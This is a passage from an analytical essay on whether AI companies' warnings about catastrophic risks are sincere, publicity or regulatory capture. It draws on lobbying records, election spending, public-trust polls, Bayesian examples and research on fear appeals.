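Events in Europe fit the distraction charge but do not prove it, because von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker law for other reasons, such as worry about European competitiveness. The AI Act also passed in 2024 with rules on uses such as hiring, where discrimination is a present concern. Kayser-Bril points out that executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium did not observe it themselves. This is a good criticism of Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company at the time, but not of Altman or Amodei, who did not sign the letter. Researchers who tested whether messages about extinction reduced readers' concern about present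 harms found no such effect.

Anthropic also publishes information about present misuse, which took up most of its September 2026 report. A company that wanted people to think only about the future would not have published it. But all the harms in the report were caused by bad users. It does not deal with discrimination, addictive design or job losses, which raise questions about the company's own product.

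The distraction and capture charges are also hard to combine, because critics who allege distraction think the companies want fewer rules, while those who allege capture think the companies want more. Both groups could be right about different companies or different laws. A company might, for example, want strict rules on biological weapons and weak ones on copyright.

### What the companies have asked for and paid for

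Three sets of proposals give a rough picture of what each company wants. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the transparency law. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for stronger controls within hours of one another, and Microsoft's AI chief did so the same week. Anthropic gave the most detailed outline for federal legislation.

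| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal rules (November 2026) | Political money in the 2026 election cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Proposed compulsory audits, evaluators inside companies and government power to block models | Millions to a non-profit linked to Public First; $1 million from Amodei to Public First |
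| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not endorse it; asked that companies be able to comply through federal or EU rules | Wants shared limits on superintelligence and proof of safeguards before each new level | Its president is among the biggest donors to Leading the Future |
| Google | Opposed it | No public endorsement | Its AI head backed a British call for a global pact on human control | Not among the main donors to either network |
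| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after it became law | No statement alongside the others | Set up its own committees for state elections |
| Microsoft | No clear public position | No clear public position | Its AI chief said there was "no path forward without regulation" | Not among the main donors to either network |

OpenAI's position on SB 1047 raises doubts about whether it meant what it said about regulation. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The following year, when California was considering narrower duties, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that the federal government should handle such matters. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred one national law, but a company that wanted credit for supporting regulation without having to obey any soon would have said the same thing.

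The positions companies took on SB 1047 also fit poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. The bill was a good opportunity for big developers to get costly rules that would keep out competitors, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Even Anthropic was hesitant, and Amodei recalls having "mixed feelings" because he thought a law written too early might impose pointless duties and miss the most important risks.

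Most of the election money went through two networks of super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The other, Public First, has substantial support from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

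The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Alex Bores, a House candidate, had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the money linked to OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz was meant to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push them.

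Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that a small group of AI companies, executives and investors donated more than $180 million in total. It treats this as one industry buying influence and drowning out ordinary voters. That is a reasonable complaint about money in politics, but adding the donations together obscures a disagreement among the donors, since much of the money paid for the two networks to oppose each other.

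Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave its millions on condition that the non-profit did not use them for elections. The condition may have little effect in practice, because if Anthropic pays for a group's other work, the group can spend other donors' money on campaigning.

Brockman's donations are the hardest part of the record to reconcile with OpenAI's warnings. On 30 November he and Altman argued in a published memo that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" and called for shared limits. Brockman had already helped pay for a campaign against one of the few American legislators who have written an AI safety law. He may have changed his mind, or he may want strict national rules and no state ones. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, which doesn't show whether he agreed with the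 goal.

Anthropic has been more consistent, but not entirely. In October 2026 it proposed an AI safety bill that would have overridden state laws, a step it had broadly opposed before. A senior Anthropic official later backed away from parts of the bill, and Curi reported growing distrust in Washington. The company says it opposes overriding state laws unless rigorous federal ones replace them.

### Sincerity, marketing and capture compared

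The table compares what a company would probably do if it had only one motive. Real companies and the people in them have several.

| | A sincere company would | A company seeking publicity would | A company seeking capture would | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Warn when new evidence appears, even at a bad moment | Warn before launches and share sales | Warn while legislators are writing rules | Warned at all of these times |
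| Wording | Include doubts and failures | Stress the model's power and leave out its failures | Stress dangers that rivals handle badly, such as open weights | Published many doubts, but sometimes left them out of summaries |
| Lobbying | Support binding rules on itself | Praise regulation but resist particular laws | Support rules that cost rivals more | Anthropic backed SB 53 and RAISE; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 |
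| Costs | Delay or withhold products | Choose cheap, visible gestures | Accept costs that rivals can bear less easily | Anthropic withheld Mythos and delayed training; OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models |

The timing of a warning is weak evidence of a financial motive. The companies are nearly always raising money, so critics can find a share sale near almost any warning. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, filed to list its shares in early June and, according to the Associated Press, began trading on 19 November. A warning on any day between January and the end of November would have come within three months of one of these events.

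Earlier dates don't help answer the question either. OpenAI created its for-profit arm a month after announcing GPT-2, which looks suspicious, but it had no chatbot to sell at the time. Amodei made his most demanding proposals 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to raise the price of the initial sale, though the company still has reason to care about its share price.

The wording of the warnings offers more evidence that they are sincere, at least in the long documents. OpenAI published ChatGPT agent's mistakes, which a company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to do. Phrases like "We cannot rule it out" are also weak advertising. The shorter texts that most people see can be bolder, like Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1. The mixture of promise and warning can irritate even sympathetic readers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier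 Essay*, complains that Amodei always begins with stories about AI's great potential and asserts them more than he argues for them.

**Lobbying** shows how the companies differ more clearly than it shows their motives. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and stricter federal rules counts against the idea that it wants only publicity, since it would have to obey those rules, but is consistent with both sincere concern and regulatory capture. OpenAI's record is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because the company opposed one demanding law and its president funded opponents of another. OpenAI looks more like an ordinary business that accepts regulation in principle but dislikes most of the rules proposed.

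If Anthropic is attempting regulatory capture, it has had little success. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the companies' September warnings had met political resistance in Washington. In early December, VandeHei and Allen noted that 11 weeks had passed since Amodei first called for a slowdown, with no new laws. This failure doesn't show what Amodei intended, but it does make the warnings an inefficient way to pursue a commercial advantage.

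Costs should be the best test of whether a company's warnings are sincere. Economists call an action a costly signal when an insincere person would find it too expensive to imitate. Several of Anthropic's actions may qualify. It kept Mythos from the general public and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. It also gave outside evaluators permanent access to examine its safety practices, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Its classifiers make its models more expensive to run. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

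These costs are real but difficult to measure. AFP reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a model every four to six weeks, so six weeks is about the time between releases. The usage credits that Anthropic offered with Mythos cost the company less than the same amount in cash and let some of the world's largest software firms try the product. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Withholding the model brought Anthropic worldwide publicity. Outsiders do not know how much the company would have earned by selling the model, so they cannot tell whether withholding it lost money overall.

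Some of the companies' offers commit them to nothing unless others act first. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a temporary halt to the most advanced development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. AFP described this condition as almost impossible to meet soon. A sincere company might well insist on it, because stopping alone could hand the lead to someone less careful, but an insincere company could make the same offer knowing that it would never have to stop.

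Anthropic's motives are even harder to separate because it uses safety to compete. In what Amodei calls a "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice, wins recruits or customers because of it, and so pushes its rivals to do the same. He writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He also thinks the strategy works better for the company in the lead. If he is right, a reputation for safety should help the business whether the company is sincere or calculating, so evidence that the warnings help Anthropic recruit would not show which it is.

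A commercial motive should make people trust a warning less, but it shouldn't make them assume the opposite. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If an independent expert would warn 90% of the time about a dangerous model and 10% of the time about a safe one, a warning from that expert raises the chance to 50%. If a company would warn 90% of the time about a dangerous model and 60% of the time about a safe one, its warning raises the chance only to about 14%. Someone who thinks the company would warn equally often in both cases should keep the estimate at 10% and change it only in response to other evidence, such as a controlled trial.

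## Do people believe warnings from companies they distrust?

Many people believe warnings from AI companies they distrust. In September 2026 most Americans said they distrusted the leaders of AI companies, yet about half thought that leaders who warned of human extinction meant it. A person can accept a company's account of a danger without trusting the company to handle it. Pollsters have asked much less about weapons, so it is harder to tell how far people believe those warnings.

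### Two polls from September 2026

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national US poll published by Quinnipiac University on 30 September, found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had "not so much", a total of 74%. Another 3% had a lot. The poll also found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% must have both distrusted the leaders and worried about survival.

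Quinnipiac also asked what worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This is close to the distinction between misuse and misalignment. The result is a little surprising because that month's alarm was mostly about misalignment, and it suggests that people were not simply repeating the industry's latest warning. But harm by humans using AI could mean fraud, surveillance or fake videos as well as a chatbot helping someone grow a virus, so the 52% does not measure belief in weapons warnings.

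The London firm Public First conducted the other poll for Politico, surveying 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei had called for a slowdown. About half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, and 26% said the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The rest took neither view.

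News outlets described the sceptical answer differently. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described it as the view that the warnings were a "marketing stunt". The Express Tribune described it as the view that they were marketing meant to make AI products appear more powerful or important. The wording could matter, since some people who would not call a warning a stunt might still agree that it makes a product look important.

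The question was whether Amodei believes his own warning about extinction, so someone could say he does and still think he is wrong. It did not cover weapons. Politico asked about the danger separately, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who were almost certain it would.

The poll cannot show that AI leaders' statements caused the public's fear, although Landymore concluded that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". People also hear about AI from films, reporters and friends. Some may even be afraid because they distrust the companies, since a powerful technology is more dangerous when greedy or careless people control it. The psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that people who had less trust in the authorities managing a hazard tended to judge it riskier, mainly when they knew little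 about it. Most people know little about AI and biological weapons, so distrust of AI companies could well increase their concern.

### Whom people trust about AI

Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust every year, asked 1,000 people in each of five countries whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. The survey took place in October 2025, almost a year before the September alarm. The table gives selected results from Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025).

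| Trusted to tell the truth about generative AI | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and family | 71% | 71% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| Scientists who study AI | 53% | 60% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| Scientists at companies that help develop AI | 43% | 47% | 47% | 65% | 87% |
| Technology journalists | 40% | 40% | 41% | 55% | 84% |
| Heads of non-profits | 38% | 40% | 36% | 52% | 80% |
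| Chief executives | 27% | 32% | 33% | 54% | 83% |
| Government regulators | 25% | 36% | 33% | 44% | not asked |

In the US, company scientists scored 16 points higher than chief executives and only 10 points lower than scientists in general. People might therefore be more likely to believe the same warning from a company's researchers than from its head, though Edelman asked about chief executives in general, not just those of AI companies. Friends and family ranked first in the US, but few of them can know first-hand how a model can help an attacker, so most will be passing on something they read.

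The differences between countries are just as large. In the same survey, 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reported that in Edelman's next survey Americans' trust in technology companies was about 30 points below that of Chinese respondents, and that the gap was wider for AI companies. Jones attributed China's high figures to tight control of information and a limited free press. A warning from an American company may meet more suspicion in some countries than in others.

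Ipsos (2026) found a milder version of the pattern in September. On average across 31 countries, 31% of people considered technology entrepreneurs trustworthy and 25% considered them untrustworthy, which put them ahead of business leaders in general. In the United States, 22% considered them trustworthy and 38% untrustworthy. Across the 31 countries, an average of 57% considered scientists trustworthy, just behind doctors.

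*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, helps explain what distrustful people want, although it had no question about trust in AI companies. It covered 1,320 US adults in June and July, before the September warnings. Most respondents (68%) thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little. Over the next ten years, 39% of respondents expected AI to be bad for the country and 18% expected it to be good.

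People were more hopeful about some uses of AI than others. In the center's spring survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research and only 16% expected it to do harm there. AI companies have promised medical breakthroughs for as long as they have warned of disaster, and many Americans seem to partly believe both messages. They are probably judging each claim separately rather than rejecting everything an AI company says.

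### Trusting a statement and trusting a company

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whose actions one cannot monitor or control. They argued that this willingness depends on how people judge the other party's ability, its goodwill towards them, and its integrity, meaning whether it keeps to principles they accept, such as honesty.

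People may rate an AI company's ability highly, because its staff know their own models better than any outsider, but still doubt that it puts their safety before its revenue. Mayer and colleagues stressed that ability is limited to a subject. A company can be excellent at training models and still misjudge how hard it is to grow a virus, which is one reason developers hire biosecurity experts.

Some Americans doubt that AI companies mean well. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask more than 1,100 Americans what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. About a third raised the companies' responsibility or trustworthiness. One woman wanted the companies kept out of rule-making because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits." The participants had volunteered and did not represent the whole population, so the interviews are better evidence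 of why people distrust AI companies than of how many do.

*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a US panel from 2023 to 2025, found that people rated AI scientists lower overall than climate scientists or scientists in general. The ratings covered credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. The main reason for the lower rating was a belief that AI research was having unintended consequences, which comes under prudence. A person who thinks AI scientists are careless has no reason to dismiss their warnings, because the warnings fit what that person already believes.

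Believing a warning also requires much less trust, in the sense Mayer and colleagues meant, than relying on a safeguard. Someone who relies on Anthropic's classifiers to stop an attacker becomes more vulnerable to Anthropic, while someone who only believes its statement that Claude might help the attacker does not. This is probably the best explanation of Quinnipiac's results. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People who feared AI but trusted its makers would need such standards less.

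The psychologist Paul Slovic gave another reason why distrust may damage a company's reassurances more than its warnings. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he argued that trust is easier to lose than to gain. In a study he described, 103 students rated how 45 invented news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. Bad news reduced trust much more than good news increased it. The only good news with a large effect was the creation of a local board with the legal power to shut the plant down.

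Slovic suggested several causes. Bad events such as accidents are easier to notice than days without them, because they make the news. They also count for more in people's judgements, and people tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Once people distrust an organisation, they avoid it or interpret its actions in the worst way, so they seldom see anything that would change their minds.

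In a weapons announcement, a company usually says that its model may be dangerous and that its safeguards will control the danger. If Slovic is right, a wary listener will find the first claim easier to believe. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, they gave people specific, memorable reasons to doubt the second. People have no comparable events to remember from the months when a classifier works as intended.

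Not everyone gives bad news more weight than good news. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested this in 2004 with 396 people in Britain, using news about genetically modified food. People who already had clear opinions mostly interpreted both good and bad news to fit them, while those with intermediate views gave more weight to bad news. A weapons warning may therefore have the most effect on people who are undecided about AI, while committed critics take it as proof of recklessness and committed enthusiasts as hype.

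### Is a warning against the company's interest?

People often find speakers more convincing when the speakers seem to be arguing against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed this in 1966 by having students read either a convicted criminal's or a prosecutor's views on how much power the courts should have. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him. When he argued for stronger ones, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

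Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken explained the effect more fully in 1978. They had students read a speech that criticised a company for polluting a river. The speech was more persuasive when the students had reason to expect the speaker to favour business, for example because of his background or his audience. The researchers distinguished two suspicions that such a surprise can remove. One is that the speaker's background distorts his view of the facts, which they called knowledge bias. The other is that he knows the facts but is unwilling to state them honestly, which they called reporting bias.

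An AI company that warns about its own product seems at first to be arguing against its own interest, like a criminal who calls for stronger courts. Most manufacturers do not volunteer that customers could use their products to kill thousands of people. Such a warning could encourage regulation, alarm customers, worry staff and be quoted in court after an attack.

A carmaker that admits its brakes fail tells buyers that the car is worse than they thought. A misuse warning is different, because a developer that says its AI model could help a terrorist with biology is also saying that the model is good at biology. Admissions of misalignment are closer to the carmaker's, because a business does not want an agent that ignores instructions. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT agent's errors in laboratory planning was also unflattering. Such admissions should be more persuasive than a warning that a model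 is dangerously capable.

The companies' business strategy weakens the comparison further. According to Axios, Amodei has argued that a company that takes precautions should develop the most powerful systems before rivals that take fewer. Someone who accepts that argument will see the danger as a reason for Anthropic to exist. In the same article, Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described the chief executives' warnings as "part fundraising" and "part justifying their existence", along with audience engagement and a little ego. Dowling is guessing about motives, but a listener who agrees with him will not be surprised by a warning and so has no reason to find the company more credible for giving it.

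The companies' behaviour also makes their warnings harder to believe. Axios noted that if they say AI is about to become vastly more powerful, the obvious response is "Then why are you racing to build it?" The criminal in the 1966 experiment only had to state an opinion, whereas listeners can compare what an AI company says with its later release of another model.

Whether a warning counts as against the company's interest depends on what it contains and on what the audience thinks the company wants. For many people in late 2026, a general statement that future models may help novices make weapons probably does not count. A decision to withhold a profitable model, or support for a law that would bind the company more tightly than its rivals, is more likely to count. Even a sincere general warning should lose some of its persuasive advantage as it becomes familiar, because the effect Eagly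 and colleagues found depended on surprise. In 2019 few people expected a technology company to call its own software too dangerous to release, but the public has since heard several do so.

Statements about a danger may be most credible when they go against the speaker's previous views or interests. Meta long played down the dangers of AI, so its AI chief's signature on the June 2026 letter on biological weapons was more informative than another signature from Anthropic. Similarly, a biosecurity organisation depends on public concern for some of its funding, so it would be unusually credible if it announced that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

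These experiments are old, and they measured students' opinions shortly after the students had read a single message. There seems to be no published equivalent for companies' warnings about AI and weapons. The closest is an experiment from April 2026, whose raw data Meijuan Zhang (2026) published in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. It gave 635 Chinese adults information about AI risks and varied whether the source was scientists, a government, an AI company or someone else. Chinese respondents trust nearly every source in Edelman's survey, so a similar experiment in the US could easily turn out differently.

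The half of Americans who told Politico's pollsters that AI leaders believe their warnings had, in effect, rejected only one of the two suspicions, reporting bias. They could still suspect knowledge bias, because people who work on AI all day, mostly with others who share their fears, may sincerely overestimate the danger. Some of these people also know things outsiders don't, because they work with models before release, so their position is a reason both to listen to them and to be careful.

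### How far should a warning change someone's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to put rough numbers on these judgements. The update depends on how much more often a source would warn about a real danger than about a false one. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help someone make a weapon, and believes the company would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of the others. Out of 100 such models, the company would correctly warn about 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and raise false alarms about 48 of the other 80. Since 18 of the 66 warnings are correct, hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

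An independent body that warned about 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others would issue 16 correct warnings and 8 false alarms, so its warning should raise the estimate to about 67%. Although it would miss four dangerous models and the company only two, its warning would be much stronger evidence of danger because it would seldom warn about safe models.

The company could be honest and still have a 60% false-alarm rate if it warns as a precaution whenever it cannot rule out a danger. Most of its warnings may then concern models that are not dangerous, so even a listener who trusted the company completely should change their mind only a little. Better evidence would help more than a better reputation for honesty.

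A second warning from the same company adds even less, because a company that has warned once will usually do so again, using the same tests, policies and wording. If it would repeat the warning 98% of the time when the danger was real and 95% of the time when it was not, the repetition should raise a listener's estimate that the danger is real from 27% after the first warning to only 28%. A listener who mistakenly counted each warning as fresh evidence would go from 20% to 27% after the first, 36% after the second and about 94% after the tenth, so a company could make people nearly certain of a danger just by releasing ten models with the same warning.

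| Source of the warning | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that always warns | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| A company with many false alarms | 90% | 60% | 20% | 27% |
| The same company, repeating itself | 98% | 95% | 27% | 28% |
| An independent body | 80% | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| The independent body, after the company has warned | 80% | 10% | 27% | 75% |

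The last row assumes the independent body did its own tests. If it only read the company's system card and agreed with it, its warning would be closer to a repetition. The same is true of a second AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models, so agreement between them provides some evidence, but they share some methods, hire from the same small group of experts and face similar commercial pressures.

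A repeated warning can still deserve attention if it comes with new evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed its five biology cases, which gave people details to evaluate that they had not had in 2025. They should respond to those details rather than to Anthropic issuing another warning.

Silence from a company that usually issues warnings could be more informative than its warnings. In the example above, the company would give no warning about 2 of the 20 dangerous models and 32 of the 80 others. If it released a model without a warning, the listener's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous should fall from 20% to about 6%. In practice, many people who distrust the company would suspect that it was hiding something, and they would need to adjust these numbers.

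A warning from an independent body also helps only if the audience thinks the body is independent. In Edelman's survey, 25% of Americans trusted government regulators to tell them the truth about generative AI, fewer than trusted chief executives. Suppose a listener thinks a government agency is so political that it would warn about 50% of harmless models, as well as 80% of dangerous ones. Its warning would raise the listener's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 29%, barely more than a warning from the company itself would.

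## What do frightening messages about AI do to people's views?

Messages about catastrophic AI risks usually make people somewhat more worried about those risks, at least for the next few minutes. They don't seem to make people care less about present harms such as job losses. But the worry has not made AI a leading political issue. Hardly any experiments have tested messages about weapons.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

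People judge a danger by more than the number of deaths it is likely to cause. From the 1970s, Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new and how controllable they seemed. Slovic explained in *Perception of risk* (1987) that most of these qualities fell into two groups, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scores high on dread if people feel unable to control it, if it could kill many people at once, or if it threatens people who get none of the benefits. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, hard to see, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by scientists.

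The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed expected deaths more closely. In one comparison, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

There seem to be no published ratings of AI-assisted biological weapons on Slovic's scales, so their position has to be inferred. They should score very high on dread, because an epidemic could kill people anywhere, and most of them would have had no say in how well a company protected its chatbot. They should also score fairly high on unfamiliarity, because nobody can see a virus, infected people may feel well for days, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of hundreds. Parts of the scenario are familiar, though,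 since most adults remember the Covid-19 pandemic and many use chatbots.

If the inference is right, people will tend to call AI-assisted biological weapons very risky whenever pollsters ask about them, even if they think an attack is unlikely. An expert who multiplies the chance of an attack by the likely number of deaths may give a lower rating. Both may have read the evidence correctly, because dread also reflects reasonable concerns about fairness and consent.

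### Threat without a remedy

Slovic's scales help explain why a danger alarms people, but not what they do once alarmed. Researchers have studied these reactions mainly through fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by describing a threat. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed one of the most widely used theories, the extended parallel process model. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger*, a study of anti-vaping messages, Witte combined several earlier theories and made fear part of the explanation again.

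Suppose a teacher and the manager of a company that sells synthetic DNA both read in June 2025 that OpenAI expected its models to help novices make biological threats.

Readers of a frightening message first judge the threat's severity, meaning how bad an attack would be, and their own susceptibility, meaning how likely it is to affect them. If either seems negligible, they lose interest and the message has little effect. If both seem high, they become afraid and go on to the next step.

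They then judge efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that an action would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can take it. The manager knows that screening orders makes an attack harder and can pay for better screening. The teacher could write to a legislator but may doubt that one letter would matter. OpenAI did not suggest any action to the general public.

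People's responses depend on whether their sense of efficacy is as strong as their fear. The manager believes there is a remedy and tries to reduce the danger, which Witte called danger control. The teacher sees no remedy and tries to reduce the fear instead, which Witte called fear control. The teacher might stop reading about AI, decide that OpenAI is exaggerating, or become angry with the company. A more frightening article would lead the manager to improve screening and the teacher to avoid the subject even more.

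Researchers had noticed such reactions long before Witte. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high school students lectures on tooth decay, and the students who heard the most frightening version changed their habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defensive reactions Janis and Feshbach identified: not paying attention, becoming hostile to the speaker, and avoiding the subject, for example by forgetting the message or playing down the threat.

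Witte's model could explain some of the hostility to AI companies' warnings, but a company could easily misuse it to avoid answering criticism by attributing all of it to fear control. Someone who dismisses a weapons warning as marketing may be defending against fear, or may have read the laboratory trials and found them unconvincing, and the remark alone doesn't show which.

### What decades of fear appeals show

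Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with more than 27,000 participants. They compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, to see whether attitudes, intentions and behaviour moved in the direction the message recommended.

On average, the frightening messages increased agreement by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person in the frightened group agreed with the message more than about 61% of the comparison group did. In the 71 samples where researchers also measured fear, it rose by one standard deviation, so the messages increased fear much more than agreement.

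Messages that told people what they could do, or assured them that it would work, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without such a statement. This supports a mild version of Witte's theory, in which these efficacy statements make a fear appeal work better. It counts against the stronger claim that fear appeals without them backfire, since those messages still had a positive effect on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of fear appeal that reliably backfired, although some individual experiments had negative results. The two averages come from different studies, so the messages with efficacy statements may have been better in other ways.

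Three more of their results bear on AI warnings:

- In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones. A company that has already described a serious attack probably gains nothing by describing a worse one.
- Messages that stressed only how severe a danger was changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the listener's own risk changed all three. Weapons warnings usually say much more about severity than about anyone's personal risk.
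- Fear appeals worked about twice as well when they recommended something people had to do only once, such as getting vaccinated, as when they recommended a lasting change. Signing a petition is more like a vaccination, and following AI policy for years is more like a diet.

Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think they work only in very rare cases, and notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Part of the difficulty is that opinions are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study had measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening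 flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

### Why health may be a poor guide

Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis included 202 samples about health. A smoker who quits lowers their own risk of cancer whatever other smokers do, but someone who persuades a senator to support DNA screening lowers everyone's risk very slightly, and only if enough other people do the same. A health campaign can therefore honestly make much stronger claims about efficacy than a campaign about AI and biological weapons can.

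Health messages usually recommend something specific, so researchers can measure whether people accept the recommendation. Most warnings about AI and weapons of mass destruction recommend nothing to the public, so an experimenter could measure whether people became more worried, but it would be unclear what counted as success.

In a 1965 experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, a strong threat to the listener's family had a large positive effect (0.84), while a threat to the whole nation had almost none (0.01). An attack on humanity is closer to the threat to the nation, but each comparison involved fewer than 30 people, so this is only a hint of how people respond to threats to a larger group.

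Efficacy could be higher, because politicians respond to pressure and a message could tell people which bill to support and when legislators will vote on it. The health research suggests that this would help, but there seems to be no published experiment comparing weapons warnings with and without such advice.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* argued that warnings about AI catastrophe are a distraction and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial.

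*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on how reading about AI affects people's views. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

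Reading only a few sentences about catastrophe made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause one. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third.

The results for present harms were mixed. In the first experiment, reading about catastrophe slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause present harms. In the second, it lowered their rating of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, which is the distraction that critics feared. That result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not replicate it. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, a slightly weaker conclusion than the one in their article's title.

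In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them. They thought the two would be about equally serious if they happened. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

The experiments address only part of the criticism. Survey participants can say they worry about both bias and extinction, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so attention to one risk can reduce attention to the other. The claim that talk of extinction changed Europe's AI law is about the actions of politicians and journalists, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

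### Longer readings and a public talk

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They analysed answers from 815 people and found little or no effect. But 97 of those people instead read excerpts from three published articles on severe, large-scale dangers from AI, including a warning that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Hou and colleagues included this group to check that reading a text could change people's views at all in a single session.

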